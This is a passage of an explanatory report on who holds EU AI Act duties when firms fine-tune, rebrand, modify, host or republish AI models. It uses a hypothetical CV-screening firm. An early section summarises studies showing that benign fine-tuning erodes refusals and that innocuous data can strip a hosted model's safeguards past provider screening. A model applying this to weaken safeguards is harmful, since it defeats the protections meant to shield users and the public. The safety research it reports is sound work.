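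Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five ordinary datasets: three of instructions with model answers, one of school maths problems and one of medical exam questions. Most runs used 1,600 examples and LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added parameters. They ran each setup with three random seeds, and also fine-tuned two of the models in full on the instruction data. They then sent 288 harmful requests to each of the 138 resulting models and used two other language models to judge the answers.

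In 84 of the 138 altered models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of the requests. After LoRA training on instruction data, it complied with 34 to 59 percent, and after full fine-tuning, with up to 84 percent. When asked how to rob a bank, the original model refused, but a version trained on one of the instruction datasets began to list the steps.

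This took very little computation. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 1,600 examples would total only 1.6 million tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold would be about 3.3 trillion, roughly two million times as many.

The amount of training also predicted the result poorly. The LoRA runs all used the same number of examples, but training on Alpaca, an instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, while training on maths or medical questions mostly had little effect. The exception was the model OLMo-2-13B, which complied with 23 to 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests after training on maths. Changing only the random seed could change the result by up to 26 points.

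A firm also can't rely on the type of data to predict how fine-tuning will affect safety. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on the same maths dataset substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no effect on that model. Different training settings may explain this, but a firm with a new dataset and its own settings would have to test its model to find out whether it had become less safe.

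Tests of released specialised models also give mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were built from and finds no significant overall improvement in safety. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. In *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for law, finance and medicine, several specialised models for law and finance had the worst scores. The *TRIDENT* result is weaker evidence, because a ranking of different models can't show that fine-tuning caused the low scores.

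A firm can easily overlook the damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that safety can collapse after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples while the model's general usefulness declines only slightly. Fennick's model could lose many of its refusals and still pass the firm's only test, which measures how well it ranks applicants. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that people can use innocuous data to weaken a hosted model's safeguards even when its provider screens the training data for explicitly harmful examples.

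The damage may be fairly easy to repair. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier that used each original model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it to the altered models at two points. At the end of the request, it still worked almost perfectly, but just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. This suggests that the models still represented the difference but acted on it less often. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples can restore refusals.

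Refusing test requests is only one part of safety, and these experiments do not measure how much harm results when a model complies. The models that Cao and colleagues tested were also smaller than the most capable ones. Ranking CVs is probably more like answering exam questions than following general instructions, so Fennick's model may have kept most of its refusals. Fennick won't know unless it tests the model, and the rules for general-purpose models probably do not require it to.

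### Is there a better test than computation?

Supporters of the threshold can accept this evidence and still prefer a clear line, because a firm can check whether it crosses the threshold with a few numbers, while a rule based on risk could require expensive tests after every change. Hacker and Holweg consider an approach that treats every fine-tune as a substantial modification until tests show otherwise. They find it more faithful to the Act's focus on risk, but worry that many smaller firms could not carry out the tests. The European Commission also defends its high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without too much regulation.

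Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), who studied the question for the Commission's research centre, found no easy alternative. Their paper, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, describes two ways to measure how far a modification changes a model. A regulator could have both versions tested and compare their abilities or their answers to individual questions. Or it could use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation or data, once experiments had shown that it predicts changes in behaviour. The researchers know of no technique for calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. The one-third threshold is a proxy of this kind, but the Commission justifies it by the effects it expects from modifications that large, and cites no experiments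 on whether smaller ones are safe.

Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect on safety. If Fennick became the provider of its altered model, it would have to document its fine-tuning and any tests it had run. It would not have to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, because only the systemic-risk duties include safety testing. The Commission's underlying test also fits the problem poorly. An ordinary model could lose most of its refusals without any "significant change" in the Commission's sense, because it would not have become more general or more capable, and under the Act systemic risk is specific to the most capable models.

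The gap is more worrying for models with systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg imagine a firm that fine-tunes such a model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the altered model's risks. The Commission could argue that the firm had significantly changed the systemic risk, but this would be hard to reconcile with its statement that modifiers become providers specifically when they cross the one-third threshold.

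Hacker and Holweg propose to keep the threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured review of whom a modification could harm and how. A firm that exceeded the threshold, or whose scan revealed a major risk, would have to evaluate the model before release, in proportion to the modification. Other firms would only have to analyse the consequences and keep records, and small firms could use templates. They also propose a voluntary repository of original models, so that if an altered model caused harm, investigators could run the same tests on the original to see whether it had the same fault.

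A consequence scan would probably catch training on hate speech. It could easily miss what Cao and colleagues found, because nothing in an ordinary set of instructions looks dangerous, and Hacker and Holweg expect well-curated industrial data to raise few concerns. They also recommend testing the model before and after fine-tuning, which is more promising, and a basic version need not cost much. Fennick could give a few hundred harmful requests to the original model and its own version, and compare the answers. If its version refused less often, Fennick could add some safety examples and test again. This would find only the dangers that the requests cover, but a firm that can pay to run eight chips for six days could afford it.

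## When building on or rebranding a system transfers its duties

Fennick's fine-tuning used far too little compute to make Fennick the provider of the altered model under the Commission's threshold. The AI Act has no compute threshold for high-risk systems like Fennick's CV-screening tool. A company can take on all of a provider's duties for another company's system by putting its own name on the system or using it for something new.

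### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25, as the EU amended it in July 2026, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- **Name:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- **Modification:** it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
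- **Purpose:** it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a staffing agency buys Fennick's screening tool and sells it as "AgencyMatch". The agency becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. The two companies can divide the duties differently by contract, so Fennick could keep the testing and monitoring. The Act does not specify whether such a contract binds the authorities or only the two companies, and it mentions these contracts only for a change of name. An agency that substantially modifies the tool can pay Fennick to do the work but is still the provider.

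A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If Fennick advertised the chatbot it resells as a way to rank job applicants, Fennick would probably change from a distributor to the provider of a high-risk system, even if it didn't change the software.

A separate rule covers AI safety components in regulated products. A company that sells lifts under its own name, for example, counts as the provider of any high-risk AI safety component it sells with them.

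These rules all concern systems. The company that trained Fennick's underlying model supplied only a model, so it was never the provider of the screening tool.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Whoever makes the change must have the system assessed again. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces this concept to EU product law. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a company need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change does not affect.

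The same change can therefore be substantial for one product and routine for another, depending on what the provider planned for. Schnurr points out that providers can choose to assess a system for a wide range of uses and settings, which takes more work at the start but lets them and their customers make more changes later without a new assessment.

Schnurr illustrates this with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then starts using the tool to evaluate employees for promotion. The department gives it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never tested it on, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider.

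He also describes four smaller changes but does not decide whether they are substantial. The table adds the result that the definition seems to support.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer regularly retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | The retailer becomes the provider if the vendor did not plan for this and the results shift enough to affect compliance |
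| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's settings page | Routine, if the new settings are within the range the vendor assessed |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy | The vendor remains the provider but needs a new assessment, unless it planned for the replacement |

It is unclear whether using the tool for all vacancies counts as a modification, because the definition requires "a change to an AI system". The vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level jobs, but the retailer has not altered it by using it for other vacancies. If this is not a modification, the retailer remains a deployer that is ignoring the instructions. Either way, nobody has tested how well the tool ranks applicants for jobs that are not entry-level, such as accountants.

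Retraining is the change most likely to make a company a provider by accident. The retailer may regard it as maintenance, but new data can change how the tool treats different groups of applicants. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. A vendor that expects customers to retrain its tool could therefore set limits on how far the results may shift.

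Schnurr recommends treating routine updates as non-substantial, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. This could allow a system to change a lot in small steps, so he suggests that the AI Office consider requiring a periodic check on whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification, though he accepts that this would add to companies' work. The check seems worthwhile for hiring tools, where a series of small changes could add up to discrimination.

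### Linked systems in a hospital

Schnurr's second case is a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. The first scores each patient's surgical risk. The second, which advises on anaesthesia, and the third, a ward alarm, both use this score, and the alarm applies tighter thresholds to high-risk patients. The fourth uses the alarm's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

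The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on more recent patients, following a plan it declared in advance. The score becomes more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward alarm's vendor tested its system with the old scores. If the new scores move some patients from high-risk to low-risk, the alarm will apply looser thresholds to them and may miss a deterioration.

Probably nobody has made a substantial modification here, because the vendor planned the change to the risk score and the alarm's own software has not changed. Article 25 therefore gives nobody a new duty, and nobody has to reassess the four systems together. The alarm's vendor and the hospital must still monitor the alarm, but they may find the problem only after the alarm has missed some patients.

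The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a broader view. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft requires companies to assess linked systems as a whole, except for genuinely separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work. This assessment determines whether systems are high-risk, and all four of the hospital's systems already are. But if the same approach applied to modifications, recalibrating the risk score could count as changing the combined system. The hospital might then be the combined system's provider, because it connected the parts. It would be poorly equipped for that role because it built none of them, but it may be the only party that deals with all four vendors.

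### General assistants and agents

A change of purpose is easy to recognise when a company builds something new. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects to a general-purpose chatbot, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. In his view, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the chatbot has not changed.

It is harder to say whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its employees a general assistant. In Schnurr's example, the personnel department still ranks candidates by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs, and some staff also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. He does not decide whether this changes the assistant's purpose, but warns that a low threshold for such a change could turn many ordinary employers into providers.

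Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the main test for personnel tools is whether a system "materially influences" a decision about a person, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). A tool that scores or ranks candidates usually does, while one that only organizes CV data or schedules interviews usually does not. A tool can meet the test even if a human recruiter formally makes the decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. A comparison of candidates that recruiters rely on would therefore probably count as high-risk use, but a summary probably would not if the recruiters also read the CVs.

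In a similar example from Schnurr, a university's teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the exams themselves. This seems further from high-risk use because the assistant produces nothing about any individual student.

Even when the use is clearly high-risk, it may be unclear who changed the assistant's purpose. A few employees may have started using it for recruitment without the employer ever deciding to do so. Schnurr wants the Commission to address this kind of gradual change.

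For many assistants the question would not arise, because the draft would treat them as high-risk from the start. If a provider presents its assistant as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules.

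This would also change who holds the provider's duties, because an employer can become the provider by changing the assistant's purpose only if the assistant was not already high-risk. If it was, its maker remains the provider and the employer is a deployer. DLA Piper reads the draft as largely confirming that the regulatory burden falls on the company directing the high-risk use. That reading seems right only for assistants whose makers have clearly excluded such uses.

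Schnurr's last version of this case involves an agent, an assistant that can plan and use other software with little supervision. If a manager asks an agent to fill ten interview slots for a sales job, it might rank the applicants to decide whom to invite, even though nobody chose to use it for recruitment decisions. Schnurr thinks the rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

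According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends the whole-system approach to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps establish whether an agent is high-risk, but not always who its provider is. If the maker advertised the agent for general office work, the maker is probably the provider. If the maker clearly excluded recruitment, the employer becomes the provider only if giving the agent access to job applications counts as changing its purpose. Otherwise, no one has the provider's duties. An employer can reduce this risk fairly easily by keeping the agent out of its recruitment database.

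### What the first provider loses and still owes

When another company becomes the provider of a system, the first provider loses that role and no longer has to assess the system, monitor it or report incidents to the authorities. The new provider takes on these duties for the whole system, including the parts it did not change. Its duties are much broader than those of a company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model, which cover only the modification. If the retailer in Schnurr's example becomes the provider by adding video analysis, it is also responsible for the vendor's CV ranking.

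The retailer would struggle to do this without the vendor's help, so the first provider must cooperate closely with the new one. Before July 2026, the Act required this only in general terms, such as "necessary information". The amendment added three specific duties, which apply where they are relevant:

- to make available enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies
- to inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
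- to give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For example, a vendor that knows its tool ranks people with foreign degrees unreliably would have to tell the retailer. The word "known" suggests that the vendor doesn't have to look for further faults. Targeted access might mean a test account rather than a copy of the model, especially because Article 25 also protects trade secrets.

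The vendor may not realise that it has lost its role, because the Act does not seem to require a modifier to notify the original provider, as Schnurr notes. The new provider must register the system in an EU database, but the vendor would have to check the database to find out. If the retailer doesn't realise that it has become the provider, it won't register anything. The vendor will probably go on monitoring the tool it sold, and nobody will assess the video analysis, although the retailer has a legal duty to do so.

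A first provider does not have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception seems to apply only when the system's purpose changes. Fennick's screening tool is already high-risk, so Fennick could not use the exception to avoid helping a customer that modifies it. Schnurr adds that the Act does not specify where a provider must state such a restriction or whether the provider must also back it up with technical safeguards.

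If the maker of a general assistant clearly excludes recruitment, it can keep the assistant out of the high-risk category and, under the exception, avoid having to help anyone who uses it for recruitment anyway. An employer that ignores the exclusion could become the provider without any right under this rule to the documentation it needs.

### The written agreement with suppliers

The employer may still have a claim under Article 25(4), which covers suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*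 (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of these models. The amended paragraph now explicitly mentions AI models.

Schnurr finds a conflict between this duty and the exception for providers that rule out high-risk use. Suppose a chatbot's terms clearly forbid using it for recruitment, and a customer builds a CV-ranking tool on it anyway. Article 25(2) excuses the chatbot's maker, as its first provider, from cooperating. But the maker also supplies an AI system for a high-risk system, and Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden such use, so it may still have to help.

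The wording suggests that the maker still has to help, because the exception begins "This paragraph shall not apply", which limits it to Article 25(2). But the exception would achieve little if another paragraph required much the same help. Schnurr considers the position unclear. The EU adopted the amendment after he wrote, changing both paragraphs without resolving the conflict. In practice, the maker could probably cut off a customer that had broken its terms, so the question would matter most if the maker had let the customer continue.

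Schnurr's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), proposes two limits on suppliers' duties. A supplier would have these duties only if it had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. It could also avoid them by ruling out high-risk use, for example in its terms of service, unless it had such a contract and its conduct showed that it knew about the high-risk use and accepted it. Schnurr thinks that once these duties apply, the parties cannot waive them but can decide how to carry them out.

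Schnurr's main argument is practical. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models. Article 25(4) seems to require the company to have separate agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI, but the company may have no dealings with OpenAI. The difficulty grows when an agent calls on dozens of online services while it runs, because their owners may not know that a hiring tool is using them. Schnurr would have the company make an agreement with Microsoft, which would collect what it needs from OpenAI. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what OpenAI would owe Microsoft, so this would depend on their contract.

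Schnurr also suggests limits on what a provider can demand. Each request should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and the provider could ask for more about components that affect the system's risks more. A supplier could publish general information, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. This seems reasonable, but he notes that Article 25(4) does not currently provide for sending information to a regulator instead of the provider.

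Under Schnurr's proposed direct-contract limit, the developer would owe Fennick no help, because Fennick downloaded its model under a public licence and has no contract with the developer about the screening tool. If the developer also qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption, it doesn't have to give Fennick the information that other model providers owe to companies building on their models. Fennick would then have to meet the Act's requirements on data and accuracy using only what the developer chose to publish. The opposite reading is impractical because the developer of a popular open-weight model can't negotiate with everyone who downloads it. Standard terms that users accept when they download the model might be a workable compromise.

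In the hospital case, the vendors of the risk score and the ward alarm may have contracts only with the hospital. The proposal would then give the alarm's vendor no right to be told when the risk score is recalibrated, although it may need this information more than anyone.

CERRE lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that gave support or input to the series containing both papers, and says they are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft would benefit from narrower duties for suppliers, since it sells a general assistant and hosts other companies' models. This is a reason to read the proposed limits with some care, but making agreements with unknown suppliers is a real difficulty.

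### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. It appears to have published neither set by early December 2026. In its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when another company becomes the provider. That draft was open for comments until 23 July 2026 and is not binding.

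Schnurr recommends listing which changes count as substantial modification and which do not, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. He also wants engineers, who make most of the changes, to be able to use the guidelines. The high-risk rules for recruitment start in December 2027, so the Commission still has about a year. But companies are already designing the tools they will sell then, and a provider that wants to be able to make changes later has to plan for them in its first assessment.

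### Changing the model in Fennick's tool

Suppose Fennick replaces the model in its screening tool with a newer one. Fennick is already the provider, so no duties pass to anyone else. It needs a new assessment if the replacement is a substantial modification, which depends largely on whether Fennick had planned for the change.

Suppose Fennick's original assessment allowed a new model as long as the tool's accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point and the gap between the shortlisting rates of applicants under and over fifty stayed below three points. The new model is four points more accurate, but the gap grows from two points to five. Fennick would probably need a new assessment despite the gain in overall accuracy.

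If the new model met both conditions, Fennick could argue that it had planned the change. Fennick would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, because the special rule in Article 43 covers systems that keep learning, and replacing a model is not learning. An authority might also doubt that Fennick could properly plan for a model that did not yet exist. If the tool was exempt from the high-risk rules because Fennick first sold it before those rules began to apply, the replacement could end that exemption.

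A customer could also change the model. If Fennick lets customers choose from three models it has assessed, a customer that switches between them remains a deployer. A customer that connects its own model has probably made a substantial modification and would become the provider of its version of the tool.

The hardest case would be if Fennick rented a hosted model and the host replaced it without warning. On a literal reading, the host is a third party that has modified a high-risk system, so it could become the provider of a screening tool it does not know about. A more sensible reading would leave Fennick as the provider, but Fennick could then be selling a tool whose current version it had not tested. Its written agreement should therefore require the host to give notice of any change and to keep the old model available while Fennick tests the new one.

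## Reselling, hosting and republishing models

A firm that rents a model depends on whoever runs it. Fennick also supplies models to outsiders. It offers its altered weights as a download and through its own cloud service, and it resells another company's chatbot. Who holds the weights mostly determines what a firm can do about a dangerous model after passing it on. Duties under the AI Act instead depend mainly on who developed the model and who first supplied it in the EU.

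### Four ways to pass on a model

When a firm resells access to a closed model, the model's developer keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can repair or withdraw the model for everyone at once. However, the developer may see only the reseller's account, not the reseller's individual customers.

A firm can also run an open-weight model on its own machines and sell access. The model's developer can then only publish a better version and hope that hosts adopt it.

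Finally, a firm can republish weights, either unchanged or altered. A firm that altered them knows what it changed, so it is better able to release a corrected version.

| Act | Who can filter and monitor use | Who can patch the model | Who can withdraw it | Role of the firm passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling access to a closed model | The developer, and the reseller if requests go through its servers | The developer | The developer for everyone, the reseller for its own customers | Distributor of a finished system; none for a bare model |
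| Hosting an open-weight model | The host | The host, for its own copy | The host, for its own service | Usually none for the model; provider of any system it builds around the model |
| Republishing unchanged weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | The republisher or the platform, for that upload only | None |
| Republishing altered weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy; the republisher can also release a new version | The republisher or the platform, for that upload only | Provider above the one-third compute threshold; otherwise probably none |

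The law defines distributors only for AI systems, so a firm that resells API access to a model without a system built around it has no legal role, although its customers can build almost anything with the model.

The platform that stores a model's weights also has some control. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face, the largest such platform, removed models relating to China's leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, in one case without publishing any request. The AI Act leaves in place the EU's liability rules for online intermediaries. These generally protect a platform until it learns that something it stores is illegal, and skipping a safety test does not by itself make a model illegal.

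### When a firm places a model on the market

Only the first supply of a model in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list many ways to do this, such as uploading the model to a public repository, offering it through an API or a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's machines, or putting it inside a chatbot or phone app. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider.

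According to the same list, a firm also places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A company that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to screen its own applicants would therefore be the model's provider. If Fennick's altered weights ever counted as a new model, Fennick would still have a provider's duties after removing the download, because its screening tool would still contain the model.

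A developer that puts its own model into its own product has placed both the model and the product on the market. The law firm Bird & Bird calls this "a rather hidden but significant legal fiction" in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, its commentary on the guidelines, and regrets that the Commission did not explain the fiction's limits.

Supplying a model outside the EU can also count as placing it on the EU market. Suppose an American developer supplies a model only in the United States, and Fennick puts it into a product that it sells in Germany. The Commission would treat the American company as the model's provider unless that company had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU. If it had, Fennick would become the provider. Fennick could then have heavier duties than if it had crossed the fine-tuning threshold, because a modifier of an ordinary model has to document only its modification.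 The guidelines set no such limit here, so Fennick might have to summarise training data that it has never seen.

The guidelines apply this rule to a firm that builds such a model into a system. They do not address a host that only offers the model to European customers, or someone who republishes its weights. Neither developed the model, so neither fits the definition of a provider well.

The provider can also be hard to identify when many people build a model together. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) warned that the rules might keep projects by scattered volunteers out of the EU. The Commission has since said that the provider is usually the project's coordinator, and sometimes the group itself. That is reasonable for an organised project, but it doesn't help much when a series of strangers each retrain the previous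 person's weights.

### What the open-source exemptions remove

The AI Act has separate open-source exemptions for systems and for general-purpose models. Article 2(12), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned, or subject to the transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. Fennick's screening tool is high-risk, so releasing it as open source would not exempt it.

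For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the exemption removes the duties to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. A developer outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The duties on copyright and training content remain, because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer does not qualify if:

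- its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for some uses or above a certain number of users
- it charges for the model, or for support without which the model doesn't work
- it offers the model only on its own platform, and the platform charges users or shows them advertisements
- it collects users' personal data in return for access, except strictly for security
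- it does not publish the weights and adequate information about the model's architecture, capabilities, limitations and use.

It is less clear which safety terms an open licence may include. The Commission says that such a licence may restrict use only to ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms, but it also accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on weapons development would probably be acceptable, but a long list of forbidden content might not be. This could affect many models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, found that licences allowing open use were losing ground, mainly to licences with acceptable-use policies.

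Bird & Bird reads the payment rule strictly, so that a model loses the exemption if its developer offers it on any platform that earns money. The Commission's wording covers only models available exclusively on the developer's own platform, and it expressly allows optional paid services alongside a free model. So if Fennick were the provider of its altered model, it could probably charge for its cloud service and keep the exemption, as long as the same weights remained free to download.

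The exemption does not pass automatically to later versions. The Commission expects an open licence to let people release altered versions on closed terms, but a company that releases one on those terms can't rely on the original developer's exemption. If its changes make it a provider, it has the full duties for those changes.

### A model that Microsoft withdrew

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of the French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and deleted it within hours. They said they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's policy required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

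Several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face before Microsoft deleted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, had also put WizardLM-2 on its service and kept it there. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", a name that includes neither WizardLM nor Microsoft. OctoAI then had a testing company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft had missed, and published the scores in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Vijil sent 9,900 provocative prompts to WizardLM-2, to the Mixtral model it was fine-tuned from, and to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100 overall, and the model it was fine-tuned from scored 89.46.

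These results suggest that Microsoft's fine-tuning made the model less toxic. The comparison with the older model is harder to trust. The older model's overall score was 92.93, even though it scored at least 95.4 in every category and did about as well as WizardLM-2 across them. WizardLM-2 did slightly worse on deliberate attacks, failing 2 of 50 while the others failed none. OctoAI also had a commercial reason to want a good result, and a toxicity test does not measure whether a model would, for example, help someone write malicious code.

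If the same thing happened under today's rules, Microsoft might have no duties for the model at all. Because it had fine-tuned Mistral's model, it would be a provider only if the fine-tuning exceeded the one-third threshold, and even then it would have to test for dangerous behaviour only if the model had systemic risk. Microsoft's internal policy was therefore probably stricter than the AI Act is now. The people who uploaded copies would have no role under the Act, since they were not the first to supply the model and many were probably not acting commercially. As a host, OctoAI would be in much the same position, but it also ran a web page where people could try the model, and that might have made it the provider of a system.

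The Commission can make a provider recall a general-purpose model from the market. This would work well for a closed model. For open weights, the provider could delete its own upload and ask others to delete theirs. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, but two years later, in April 2026, losclouds' directory entry *WizardLM-2 8x22B* still listed the model as available through the service OpenRouter for $0.62 per million tokens.

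### DeepSeek's model on American clouds

A host can add safeguards that the developer did not. In January 2025 Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on its Azure cloud. Microsoft said it had tested the model's safety, and it switched on its own content filter by default, though customers could opt out. Amazon offered the same model and recommended its own filter, which customers had to set up. Protection therefore varied by host, and anyone who downloaded the weights got neither company's filter. Microsoft and Amazon added these safeguards by choice. As hosts of a model that DeepSeek had already published, they would probably have no role under the AI Act for the model itself.

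In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. It republished the altered weights and also hosted the model on its own API. Perplexity said it had used about 40,000 prompts, which almost certainly puts the retraining far below the one-third threshold. On the Commission's approach, DeepSeek would remain the model's provider, even though Perplexity had deliberately changed the model to behave in ways DeepSeek had trained it not to. Perplexity also gave the model a new name, so lawyers who think that renaming makes a firm the provider would disagree, as they would about "Fennick-Recruit".

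### Cursor's model and its Chinese base

In March 2026 Cursor, an American programming software company, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a user intercepted the software's traffic within hours and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5", a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of Cursor's founders acknowledged that not mentioning Kimi was a mistake.

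Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes two stages of further training. Cursor first trained the model on a large amount of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in settings that imitate real use of its software. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training favours the more successful attempts.

This was a much larger modification than Fennick's. Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the total computation came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. On those figures, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third threshold. If Cursor sells its software in the EU, it is probably the provider of Composer 2 as a general-purpose model. Composer 2's specialisation in coding probably doesn't change this, because the Commission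 counts code as text and excludes only models that can't do a wide range of tasks. Composer 2 also writes plans, answers questions and searches the web.

Composer 2 might even have systemic risk in the Act's sense. If Cursor added three times as much computation as Moonshot used, the total is four times Moonshot's, and it passes 10²⁵ operations if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, so by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, Moonshot would have reached that figure with about 13 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a recent model of this size. The Commission would then presume systemic risk if it counted both companies' training together. This calculation depends on one executive's rough estimate, but it shows that a firm can start from a freely available model and end up with the Act's heaviest duties for models.

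BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that the licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. BestHub concludes that Cursor exceeded the limit because investors valued it at $29.3 billion, but that valuation doesn't establish Cursor's revenue. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". The terms of that partnership may have differed from the public licence.

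Moonshot trained the base model, Fireworks ran the machines, Cursor trained and sold the final version, and customers used it to write software. Until the user looked at the traffic, customers had no easy way to know that Moonshot was involved, so a customer that heard of a fault in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to check Composer 2 for it.

Cursor's role may soon become simpler. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article about its later model, Composer 2.5, reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch. Cursor would be the original developer of those models, and its duties would cover each model as a whole.

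### Written agreements with unknown downloaders

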